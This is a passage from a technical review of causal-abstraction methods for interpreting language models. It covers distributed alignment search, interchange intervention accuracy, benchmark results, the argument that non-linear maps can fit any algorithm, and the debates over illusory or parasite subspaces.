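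Each search used 20,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs. The table gives the best of three random starts at the best of many layers and tokens, which slightly inflates the figures in all four rows. The two boundary models reach Alpaca's own accuracy, and the other two score only slightly above a random rotation. Each boundary variable needed 5 to 10% of the vector's dimensions. The signal was strong around layer 10, just after the price in the prompt, and appeared in later layers at the final token.

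Wu and colleagues then tested whether the alignments they had learned still worked when they changed the prompt:

- After training only on the range $5.49 to $8.49, they tested the lower-limit variable on $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 94% on the old range and 95% on the new one.
- They put one of twenty irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." For the two-boundary model, IIA fell from 86% to 83%.
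- They asked for "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no". IIA again came to 83%, but it dropped at the final token in the top few layers.

The last result is the most informative because the same subspace worked for both wordings in the middle layers, which is evidence that the variable's encoding is shared as well as its role. Near the output, the alignment carried over less well, and the vector seems to hold something closer to the word Alpaca is about to produce.

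As a control, they ran the search on a LLaMA with random weights, which cannot do the task. IIA still reached up to 69%, about the same as always giving the more common answer. They could also find a subspace that pushed the network towards "dog" and "give". But on all the changed prompts, the random network's score fell to 0%. Transfer to changed prompts therefore distinguished Alpaca's boundary variables from an accident of the search, which a moderate IIA alone would not have done.

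This is an old result about a weak model, and Wu and colleagues report that they struggled to find other multi-step tasks that open models of the time could do. They varied the prompt's wording and format but did not try another language or another question about the same range.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

A swap that produces the predicted change may also have effects that nobody looked for. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset to test for such effects, with facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Suppose a researcher has found a subspace for a city's continent. The base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of", and the source prompt mentions Tokyo. After the swap, the model should answer "Asia". But if the base prompt is "People in Paris speak", the same swap should leave the answer as "French".

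The first demand gives a score called Cause, the share of swaps after which a question about the chosen attribute gets the source's value. The second gives Iso, the share after which questions about other attributes keep the base's value. The overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

A subspace that held everything about the city would score close to 100% on Cause and 0% on Iso, and one with no effect would do the reverse. Both would average about 50%, which is therefore the baseline.

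Ordinary DAS trains only on the first demand. Huang and colleagues added a version that trains on both, and it scored highest of the methods they compared on Llama-2 7B. They point out that a perfect score may be impossible for some attributes, such as a city's country and continent, because the country determines the continent. This would be a fact about the model. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reports later results consistent with this. For cities in Google's Gemma-2 2B, DAS scored 85% for continent, 70% for language and 67% for country at the best layer, while random subspaces of the same size scored 62%, 55% and 51%. DAS found something for each attribute but did not cleanly separate any of the three from the others.

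### The benchmark, and the carry

For years each new method came with its own tests, so methods were difficult to compare. In the variable-localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), Mueller and colleagues fix the high-level models and the pairs of prompts, and anyone can submit a method for locating the variables. They also drop every prompt that the language model answers wrongly, so its mistakes cannot explain a low score.

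Here are their results for Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer. Muratore and Mathis supply the column for random subspaces.

| Variable | Random subspace | Whole vector | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of the correct option, simple questions | 31% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Position of the correct option, simple questions | 33% | 68% | 73% | 65% | 91% |
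| Position of the correct option, science questions | 33% | 72% | 82% | 67% | 84% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 26% | 45% | 58% | 55% | 65% |

The answer's letter is easy to transfer between prompts because, late in the network, copying the whole activation vector copies the answer. The answer's position is a better test, and distributed alignment search (DAS) clearly did best on it for the simple questions. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons, which counts somewhat against the idea that each feature represents one concept.

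DAS also had the highest score for the carry, with 65% at the best layer and 54% averaged over layers. A random subspace scored 26%, so the DAS subspace does have some bearing on the carry. But even at the best layer, about one swap in three gave the wrong sum on prompts that Llama answers correctly, which is too many to say that anyone has located the variable. Muratore and Mathis add that the addition results differ between published versions of the benchmark paper, and that these figures come from the latest version, which they could reproduce.

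Despite the low score, Llama might still encode a carry in a form that no rotation can isolate. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on the benchmark, reports that non-linear methods substantially improved scores in this track. Because these methods use a more flexible map, their success is weaker evidence about the network.

### Doing without the algorithm

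IIA compares only final answers, not the variables and rules the high-level model used to reach them, so two algorithms that predict the same answers after the same swaps get the same IIA even if they work very differently.

From this, Muratore and Mathis conclude that if only the predicted answers count, researchers did not need to write an algorithm before studying the model. Their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), instead requires a list of the answers that the variable can produce and a rule for how a swap should change them.

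In the multiple-choice example, the list for each question is its own labels in order. The model supplies the rest. If it gives label $i$ a probability of $p_i$, its "reading" of the question is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Suppose the model gives X a probability of 0.70 and W, Y and Z 0.05 each. Dividing each by their total, 0.85, gives a reading of (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06). The target is for the base question to have this same reading over its own labels after the swap, with 82% on B. PSI then trains $Q$ towards that target on randomly paired prompts, using the same patching equation as DAS, without needing anyone to specify which option is correct.

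For the carry, the list contains the two possible sums, one with the carry and one without. Writing the list requires knowing how to add, so using it saves little.

On the benchmark, PSI did about as well as DAS. In Llama, PSI scored 91% for position on the simple questions, 92% on the science questions and 64% for the carry. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same amount of training at one layer of Gemma, the methods' scores were within about two points of each other. On the RAVEL task, PSI did worse than DAS for every attribute. Most of the benchmark scores come from a single training run.

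For the carry, PSI's subspace still scored only 46% at one layer of Gemma. When Muratore and Mathis restricted the patched model's output to the two listed sums, it gave the predicted one 71% of the time, against 50% for guessing. So the swap often moved the model towards the right sum, but it did not set the carry cleanly, because the model then wrote a third number.

A subspace trained on the model's own answers transfers the model's mistakes more often than one trained on the correct answers. Muratore and Mathis used 2,241 school science questions, of which Gemma answers 80% correctly, and tested on 589 new question pairs. In 111 of these pairs, Gemma had answered the source question wrongly. The swap transferred that wrong choice in 86% of the 111 cases with PSI, which trains on the model's own answers, and in 72% with a subspace trained on the correct answers. The variable at this location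 is better described as "the option that Gemma favours" than as "the correct option".

They also trained a small controller that writes a chosen answer into the subspace without a source prompt. It succeeded 95% of the time for the position of the correct option and 64% of the time for the carry. An ordinary swap succeeded 51% of the time for the carry, which is about chance.

PSI reduces the compute needed for the search, but the objection that motivated it also limits what a high IIA can show. The benchmark's model of multiple-choice questions treats the position of the right option as the output of a lookup table, so even a perfect score would not show how the network finds that option. Muratore and Mathis still use IIA to judge their method, but they acknowledge that more than one subspace may pass the test and that a subspace may change the answer through a mechanism unrelated to the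 variable.

### Held-out pairs from the same templates

Wu and colleagues trained the rotation for Alpaca, which has 16.8 million parameters, on 20,000 pairs. A rotation with that many parameters could fit quirks of its training pairs. A high score on new pairs from the same template makes this unlikely, because it shows that the subspace works for other prices, names or numbers in the same sentence.

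Testing a subspace on new fillers in the same template cannot show that it would work in another sentence, because whatever is constant across the template is also constant in the test. If every question labels its options with capital letters, a subspace that depends on capital letters passes the test. Some datasets also hold out templates. RAVEL has one split with new cities in the old templates and another with the old cities in new templates, but neither split puts new cities in new templates.

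Muratore and Mathis tested whether subspaces trained on questions with capital-letter labels still worked when the options were relabelled. The subspaces came from layer 17 of Gemma and scored around 90% on held-out pairs with the original labels. Without further training, they counted how often swapping the subspace's contents from a source question into a base question gave the base question the source's position. With lowercase letters in both questions, the swap worked every time. With digits in the source and capital letters in the base, it worked on 92 to 96% of pairs. When the base question had digits, it worked on only 45 to 49%, compared with about 32% for a random subspace, even though Gemma answers 95% of such questions correctly. The results were similar for DAS and PSI.

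So Gemma computes the position for a question with digits in a form it can use to answer a question with letters, but its answers to questions with digits do not depend on that position in the same way. A further control suggests why. Muratore and Mathis copied the whole vector from one question with digits to another. The options ran from 1 to 4 in order, so label and position coincided, and the copy should have worked whichever of the two the vector held. It worked on only 49% of pairs. For these questions, much of the information that determines the answer must therefore reach the output by another path, and better directions within this vector would not have helped. The 90% result on lettered questions alone would not have revealed this.

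## How flexible the mapping may be

Some of the non-linear methods that raised scores on the MIB benchmark re-describe a model's activations more flexibly than a rotation can. The definition of causal abstraction allows this because it requires a translation to be invertible but not linear, so the translation can bend and stretch the space of activations as well as rotate it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if invertibility is the only limit, then under fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task with an IIA of 100%. A researcher could therefore match the same addition network perfectly to an algorithm that carries and to one that combines a rough estimate with a last digit.

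### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including those that take their values from runs that are themselves patched. It has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could put them in a numbered list. Text qualifies, because every prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce exactly the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that an untrained transformer has this property with probability 1, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic.
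- Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the later layers prefer it to all others. Language models can violate this in principle, because the final layer may be too narrow for every token in a large vocabulary to come out on top, but it seems to hold well enough in practice.
- The algorithm fits into the network in the right order. The network needs enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron, with causes before effects and at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
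- The network solves the task.

None of these is about how the network gets its answers.

### How the proof builds a map

The proof is easiest to follow for the carry at a single layer. The map gives the layer new coordinates and assigns one of them to the carry. Since the inputs are countable, the layer can produce only countably many activation vectors, while a coordinate can take any real value, so the map can give each vector its own code number in *every* coordinate. Every coordinate, including the one assigned to the carry, then encodes the whole problem 27 + 64. To read the carry, one decodes the problem and does the addition.

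Swapping in the carry coordinate from 18 + 11 gives a mixture, with the code for 18 + 11 in one coordinate and the code for 27 + 64 in the rest. No prompt produces this mixture, so the builder of the map is still free to choose which activation vector it stands for. The algorithm predicts 81, so the builder pairs the mixture with one of the vectors that make the later layers answer 81. A swap from 38 + 45 gives a different mixture, which the builder pairs with a vector that produces 91. Two mixtures can't share a vector, because the map has to be invertible. But there are always enough vectors, because a small enough change to a vector leaves the answer the same, so each answer has uncountably many. Sutter and colleagues then extend the construction layer by layer to algorithms with variables at several depths.

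This map passes both checks of the carry test, but the map is doing the addition. The network contributes only the ability to produce any answer when someone sets its activations suitably. With a different list of predictions, the same procedure would "find" the rough estimate and the last digit.

If nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its own answer, so this is the case where the proof requires the network to solve the task. When a swap creates a mixture, the map can supply the right answer whether or not the network could have. A network that fails at a task might therefore still get a high IIA.

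### Networks with a known algorithm

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map in practice. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and only chooses groups of them. The linear map is the kind that DAS learns. The non-linear map is a reversible residual network (RevNet), a neural network in which every step can be undone.

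The first experiments used the equality task and a network with three layers of 16 neurons and an accuracy above 99%. With linear maps, the IIA for the equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to perfect in every layer. The drop therefore depended on the kind of map, although it had seemed to show where the network keeps its variables. The most flexible map still reached an IIA above 80% on an untrained network, which performs the task only at chance.

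A different task gives a sharper test, because Sutter and colleagues knew the right answer in advance. The input is three pairs of objects, and the network should say yes if the middle pair match and at least one of the other pairs match too. One algorithm ("and-or-and") checks the first and middle pairs together, checks the middle and last pairs together, and says yes if either check succeeds. The other ("and-or") works out whether the middle pair match and, separately, whether at least one outer pair match, and requires both. The two algorithms always agree on the answer but have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the variables of the first algorithm in its second layer, and another to hold those of the second. They then searched each network for both algorithms. These are the approximate scores from the second layer on:

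| Network trained to use | Algorithm searched for | IIA, linear map | IIA, non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-or-and | And-or-and | 100% | 100% |
| And-or-and | And-or | 75% | Almost 100% |
| And-or | And-or | 100% | 100% |
| And-or | And-or-and | 65% | 100% |

The linear map identified the right algorithm both times, while the non-linear map, a RevNet, barely distinguished the two. Memorising can't explain this similarity, because the test inputs were newly drawn random vectors. The RevNet must have learned enough about the task to produce the right answer for new swaps too. The comparison somewhat favours linear maps, because Sutter and colleagues trained the variables into fixed groups of neurons, the easiest kind of encoding for a linear map to find. If they had used a non-linear encoding, the linear map might have missed both algorithms.

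None of the three kinds of map could fit an algorithm that copies the whole first object into a variable and computes everything else from there. The theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist, yet IIA stayed around 50%. With 1,000 training samples, the RevNet scored over 99% on those samples, but with 1.28 million it never got above 55%, even on its training data. As far as Sutter and colleagues could tell, the network being studied had not lost the information, since in ten repeats with 1.28 million inputs each, no two inputs shared the same activations. But the differences that carried the information had become very small. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same equality values were about 45 times nearer than the closest inputs with different values, compared with about two times in the raw inputs. Sutter and colleagues think the RevNet was too small to use such fine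 distinctions. If so, the success of a map of limited size still depends on what the network has kept in usable form, and a failure can be informative even though the theorem guarantees that some map would work.

### Pythia before and after training

Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, on the indirect object task. Their algorithm for the task has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. They swapped half of the new coordinates at the middle layer.

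Sutter and colleagues tried models of four sizes, and only those with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the non-linear map got near-perfect IIA on *untrained* models of every size, down to 31 million parameters. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

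The 410-million-parameter model starts to solve the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including the one before training. A four-layer RevNet did nearly as well but dipped at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

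So the more the model had learned, the simpler the map could be. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify trusting the linear map over a complex one, though they are tempted to. The reason to trust it would be that a complex map seems to compute parts of the task that the model later learns, while the linear map's accuracy follows the model's. But in some cases the linear map scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

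### New names

Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not guarantee that a map can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data used the same names but had no sentences in common. When they repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with different names in the training and test data, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

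The paper's discussion section describes this as a general failure of the learned map to carry over to new names. But in the appendix, the map failed only on the untrained model, which is a narrower result and a more encouraging one for anyone who wants to use these methods. Changing the prompts similarly separated Alpaca from a LLaMA with random weights. If a map works for new names in a trained network but not in an untrained one, it has picked up on something the network learned in training.

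This is a single test at one layer of one model. It also doesn't show that the model uses the algorithm in question, because Sutter and colleagues didn't try a rival algorithm on the new names. In the task with three pairs, the wrong algorithm passed on new inputs.

### Are variables linear?

Allowing only linear maps rules out the proof's construction, but this helps only if networks store variables linearly. The *linear representation hypothesis* is that they do, with each variable in a linear subspace of the activations. An older and stricter hypothesis is that the natural units are single neurons or groups of them. A non-linear hypothesis allows any encoding.

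Geiger, Harding and Icard cite many studies in which linear methods found variables in language models, in tasks such as recalling facts, judging truth and following grammar. They point out that these studies all assume that any variables are encoded linearly, and so could not have found any other kind. A separate reason to expect linear encodings, which neuroscientists also give, is that later stages can easily use information that a linear function can extract.

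Some studies provide evidence on the other side. In a study of syntax, White and colleagues (2021) found that non-linear probes did better than linear ones with the same number of parameters. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its size gives the position. If a symbol occurs at two positions, the vectors for both occurrences lie along the same line, so no subspace holds the symbol at just one position.

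Some of the best-known counterexamples to linear representation may still fit a linear mapping. For example, language models place the days of the week around a circle, which lies in a plane. If that plane contains nothing else, a rotation can isolate it, and researchers can then swap the day as a whole. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn (2024) argue that linearity depends on whether features add and scale properly, and that a feature may have several dimensions.

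Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model holds a causal variable in a non-linear form. Most searches have used linear maps, so this supports linear encoding less than it seems to. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues cite three further studies from 2026 as part of growing evidence for more complex encodings. Linear maps are still a sensible place to start.

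### The earlier dispute over probes

Researchers had much the same argument about probes. A powerful enough probe can itself compute anything the prompt determines, as with the carry, while a weak one may miss information the model uses. Choosing a probe therefore meant assuming something about how networks encode information, which was what researchers wanted to find out.

According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody settled the question. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues (2020) proposed reporting the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity instead of choosing one probe. Others trained probes to give short descriptions of the data, or trained them without labels.

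An intervention tests whether a model uses a representation by changing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. This works if the experimenter changes the activations directly. But if a learned map determines the change, the map can perform the computation being attributed to the model, just as a strong probe can.

### Could a rock add?

Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this problem to the philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992), who attacked the idea that a physical system carries out a computation whenever its states can be matched to the computation's states in the right order. For example, a rock passes through many physical states as it warms in the sun. If we may label those states however we like, we can make the labels follow the steps of an addition, so the rock would count as doing addition.

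David Chalmers replied that each part of a computation's state needs its own counterpart in the physical system, and that these counterparts must affect one another as the computation requires, even in situations that never occur. A rock doesn't meet these conditions, because changing one piece of it won't change the others in the way the steps of an addition require. Constructive abstraction sets similar conditions for a neural network.

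Geiger, Harding and Icard see the 2025 theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument, because every algorithm still fits even when demands like Chalmers's are met. Each variable has its own coordinate, and every swap has the predicted effect. But the choice of what counts as a part is still open, and an unrestricted map lets us choose parts that suit the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under matching interventions does not settle this choice.

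One response is to allow only "natural" parts, or to require an independent theory of what a state represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that such requirements go beyond the view that a causal explanation shows how to control a system and what would happen if things were different. On that view, a contrived map is acceptable because it gives perfect control of the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. They are willing to accept that a network implements every algorithm for its task in this minimal sense, but deny that every such claim explains much.

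They think a good explanation also helps us predict what a system will do in cases we haven't studied. We usually see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, the task is often open-ended, and we may want to know how the system will change with more training. A map that gives control would probably be enough, they say, if we cared only about one fixed network on a fixed list of inputs. A map is more likely to help beyond that if it uses the network's own encoding, so that the network, rather than the map, turns a new kind of input into the right value of the variable. They see this as a partial argument for linear maps, and expect the right restriction on maps to differ between systems and tasks.

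Prediction seems the right standard, but how much it rules out depends on how far the new cases differ from those used to build the map. The map in the proof fails this standard completely, because its builder has to work out the algorithm's answer to every swap before the map can produce it. The maps that Sutter and colleagues trained on the untrained Pythia model failed when the names changed. But the RevNets that fitted the wrong algorithm in the task with three pairs met the standard on fresh inputs, which came from the same distribution as the training data. The new cases probably have to differ in kind, as a new format or language does, to expose a map that has itself learned the task.

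### Choosing a map in practice

Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to decide case by case. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is linear; otherwise, researchers face some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that alignment maps are not unique. It defines representations using linear maps but limits how much they can stretch a vector, which prevents a map from amplifying a faint trace of a variable into a strong signal.

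In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe choosing a map as a trade-off between expressivity and identifiability. Rotations can fail on tasks that need a more flexible map, but more flexible maps are more likely to find pathways unrelated to the proposed variable. Even some linear maps can find such pathways. The paper still recommends flexible maps where simple ones fail, provided that researchers check the pathways carefully.

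Suppose a non-linear map raised the IIA for Llama's carry from 65% to 95%. The increase would be little evidence that Llama has a carry variable if the same search scored as high on a Llama with random weights, or for an algorithm that combines an estimate with a last digit. The evidence would be much stronger if both of those scores were far lower and the map trained on "The sum of 27 and 64 is" also worked on "27 + 64 =".

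## Mappings that pass the test without reflecting the model's computation

Unlike an unrestricted map, a linear map cannot do a whole task by itself, but it can still pass an interchange test without reflecting the network's computation. It can use one quantity in the activations to change another, even if the network never connected the two.

### A direction made of two inactive halves

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network that copies a number. The network turns the input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$. The third value carries the number to the output. The first varies with the input but has a weight of zero, so it is *disconnected*. The second could change the output but is 0 for every input, so it is *dormant*.

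Patching from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the swap succeeds, even though neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ affects the output in normal runs. It succeeds because the disconnected value $h_1$ differs between the two inputs, and patching along this direction uses that difference to change the dormant value $h_2$, which then changes the output.

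Makelov and colleagues expect this to happen in the MLP layers of transformers too. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce 768 outputs. The matrix's *null space*, where changes don't affect the layer's output, therefore accounts for at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions. Information about the prompt there can supply the disconnected half.

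Makelov and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task. According to earlier work by Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for one direction that encodes the repeated name's position, first in this MLP and then in the residual stream. They measured how often a patch switched the answer and how much it reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name, where a 100% reduction means no preference remains.

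| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The prompts in each pair differ only in the order of the names, so swapping the whole MLP layer transfers all its position information. This swap slightly helps the model give the right answer. Yet swapping one direction inside the layer removes almost half of the model's preference, and most of that effect disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. For a direction in the residual stream, most of the effect remains after the same removal.

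Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP might instead represent the position twice, in two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They find this implausible because, by their argument, such a pair would exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate. They also apply their account to model editing, where a small change to a weight matrix can make a model output a new fact by activating a dormant path, even if the matrix never stored the old fact.

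### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend DAS, which several of them helped to develop. They say that these cases are facts about how a network arranges its representations, and that "illusion" is the wrong word for them. (Geiger later became a co-author of the conference version of the paper he was replying to.)

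Their best argument is that a direction that really carries a variable will usually lie partly in the null space of later weights, so a disconnected part is not evidence against the direction. Earlier layers determine how activations vary from prompt to prompt, and nothing forces that variation to be at right angles to the null space, which depends on the later weights.

The reply's numerical counterexample is less convincing, because it patches along a vector shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. The counterexample applies the check to $h_3$ in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues consider the true carrier. Removing the disconnected part of the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the right answer. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives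 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but in this network it removes the discrepancy. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after the same removal and rescaling, because the output responds to only one direction in the hidden layer. The copying network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the experiments, although their own runs agree with the original measurements, at about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They argue that an IIA of 4.2% is, by the usual standard, a failure to find the variable, so DAS has not misled anyone. They also object that the log-odds measure can change a lot when behaviour stays the same. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the measure falls by about 50%. But GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1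 on this task, and a 46.7% reduction would bring that down to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of that size would change the answer.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so training may only have found a direction that returns the source's answer.

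The result of swapping the whole layer is hard to explain if GPT-2 uses this MLP to pass on the position. The reply does establish that a disconnected part alone is not a reason to reject a direction.

### Activations outside the usual range

In the copying network, the patch sets $h_2$ to 2, although $h_2$ is 0 for every input. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies more generally how often interventions produce activations outside a model's natural range and when that matters.

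Interventions can easily produce activations unlike those the model produces naturally. Suppose the activations for one class of prompts fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this. They also compared altered and natural activations for three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS on Alpaca's price task. In each case, the altered activations differed more from the natural ones than samples of natural activations differed from each other.

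Whether this is a problem depends on the claim the intervention is supposed to support. A change in the null space of all later computation doesn't undermine a claim about the model's answers. Neither does a change in the size of a variable if the later layers use only its sign. But a change that doesn't affect the answer may still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

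The harmful cases involve *hidden pathways*, parts of the network that are inactive on natural inputs but become active under the intervention. Grant and colleagues build a network that answers A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero. On natural inputs, the third unit is always 0. They take the difference between the average activations for classes A and B and add it to the activations for a B input. The network switches to A, as intended. But for one of the two B inputs, the entire sum of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which no natural A input activates.

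The damage can also go unnoticed. In an extended version of the network, the same patched activation gives A when a separate context value is below 0.75 and a third answer, C, when that value is higher. Natural inputs produce C only when the context value is at least 1. A researcher who tested only context values below 0.75 would see the intended answer every time.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. After a swap, the high-level model specifies the value each variable should now have. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched activation and the average natural activation of prompts that have those values. On the Alpaca task, a small penalty brought the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA.

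Grant and colleagues also tried a version of the penalty that applies only to the subspaces assigned to variables, using artificial data with ten classes. It reduced the divergence measure from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was above 99% with and without it. When they trained a map on one group of classes and tested it on another, the penalised version did better, and larger divergence in training was associated with lower IIA on the new classes. This is evidence that staying within range helps a map generalise, though it comes from a small synthetic network. Grant and colleagues caution that the penalty does not distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and that reducing divergence may not remove every hidden pathway.

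### When gender appears to control number

A map can also succeed for the wrong reason when activations stay within their natural range. Suppose a model's state has two coordinates, gender and number, and a positive number yields a plural verb. "Man" is (−1, −1) and "woman" is (1, −1). Both are singular, and gender has no effect on the verb.

Two new coordinates, $z_1 = \text{gender}$ and $z_2 = \text{number} - \text{gender}$, can also describe the state. The map to these coordinates is linear and invertible, since number is $z_1 + z_2$.

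| State | (gender, number) | $(z_1, z_2)$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "man" | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | Singular |
| Source: "woman" | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | Singular |
| "Man" with $z_1$ from "woman" | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | Plural |

Swapping the gender coordinate makes the verb plural, even though gender never controlled number. The swap holds $z_2$ at 0, which keeps gender and number equal, so the map makes number rise by 2 when gender rises by 2. The patched state (1, 1) is not unusual, since one would expect the same state for "women".

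This example has only one masculine state and one feminine state, so it covers only swaps where the base and source differ in gender. In a real model, two masculine subjects, such as "man" and "king", would have slightly different gender coordinates, and the map would turn a swap between them into a change in number too. The map passes the test only if such changes are too small to alter the verb.

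### The conditions for a parasite feature

*Parasite Features* gives general conditions under which this works. Sutter and colleagues call a direction that separates two classes of prompts a *discriminative direction*, and one that controls some aspect of the output a *steering direction*. A *parasite feature* combines a discriminative direction with a steering direction that is causally unrelated to it, so that it looks like one variable. Their theorem has three conditions:

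1. Steering: along the steering direction, the output is of one kind above a threshold $t$ and of the other kind below $-t$.
2. Discrimination: along the discriminative direction, every prompt in one class lies above a threshold $u$ and every prompt in the other lies below $-u$.
3. Separation: the two directions are not parallel, and

$$\frac{g}{r} > \frac{m + t}{2u}$$

Here $g$ is the smallest distance from any prompt to a steering threshold, $m$ is the largest distance from any prompt to zero along the steering direction, and $r$ is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction.

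If these hold, then under some invertible linear map every swap between classes gives the output that the false algorithm predicts, and every swap within a class leaves the output as it was. The patched activation is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big[d \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})\big]\, w$$

The map reads the difference between the two prompts along the discriminative direction $d$ and writes it along another direction, $w$. The map's builder can choose $w$ so that each unit of difference moves the activation by an amount $c$ along the steering direction. Prompts from different classes differ by more than $2u$, so if $c$ exceeds the right side of the inequality, a swap between them always moves the activation past the threshold. If $c$ is below the left side, a swap within a class never moves it past the threshold. The third condition guarantees that some $c$ satisfies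 both requirements.

In the gender example, $c$ is 1. Suppose masculine subjects range from −1.2 to −0.8 on gender, feminine subjects range from 0.8 to 1.2, and the verb is reliably singular when number is below −0.5 and plural when it is above 0.5. A swap between two masculine subjects can raise number from −1 to at most −0.6, which is still singular. A swap from a feminine subject into a masculine one raises it to at least 0.6, which is plural. The map therefore passes if swaps within one gender are supposed to change nothing, and Sutter and colleagues trained theirs that way. Taken literally, the false algorithm would also predict a plural verb when both subjects are feminine, but the verb stays singular in that case. If masculine subjects ranged from −1.5 to −0.5 instead, a swap between two of them could raise number to 0, where the verb is no longer reliably singular.

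DAS normally learns a rotation, which must read and write along the same direction and so cannot amplify a small difference. In the original example, the best single rotated direction raises number only to 0. If gender were at −3 and 3 instead, a direction at 45 degrees would raise number to 2. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for rotations under stricter conditions, which mainly require the classes to be far enough apart along the discriminative direction.

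### Pythia and the verb

In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole activation vector, applies an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swaps the first coordinate.

The first experiment was an attempt to make subject gender control verb number in Pythia 1B. Given "The woman next to the counter", the false algorithm predicts "are". All the subjects were singular, and the 400 training pairs included some whose subjects had the same gender, for which a swap should change nothing. On 50 held-out pairs, the new map moved the model strongly towards the verb form that the false algorithm predicts, and did so more consistently across layers than a plain rotation.

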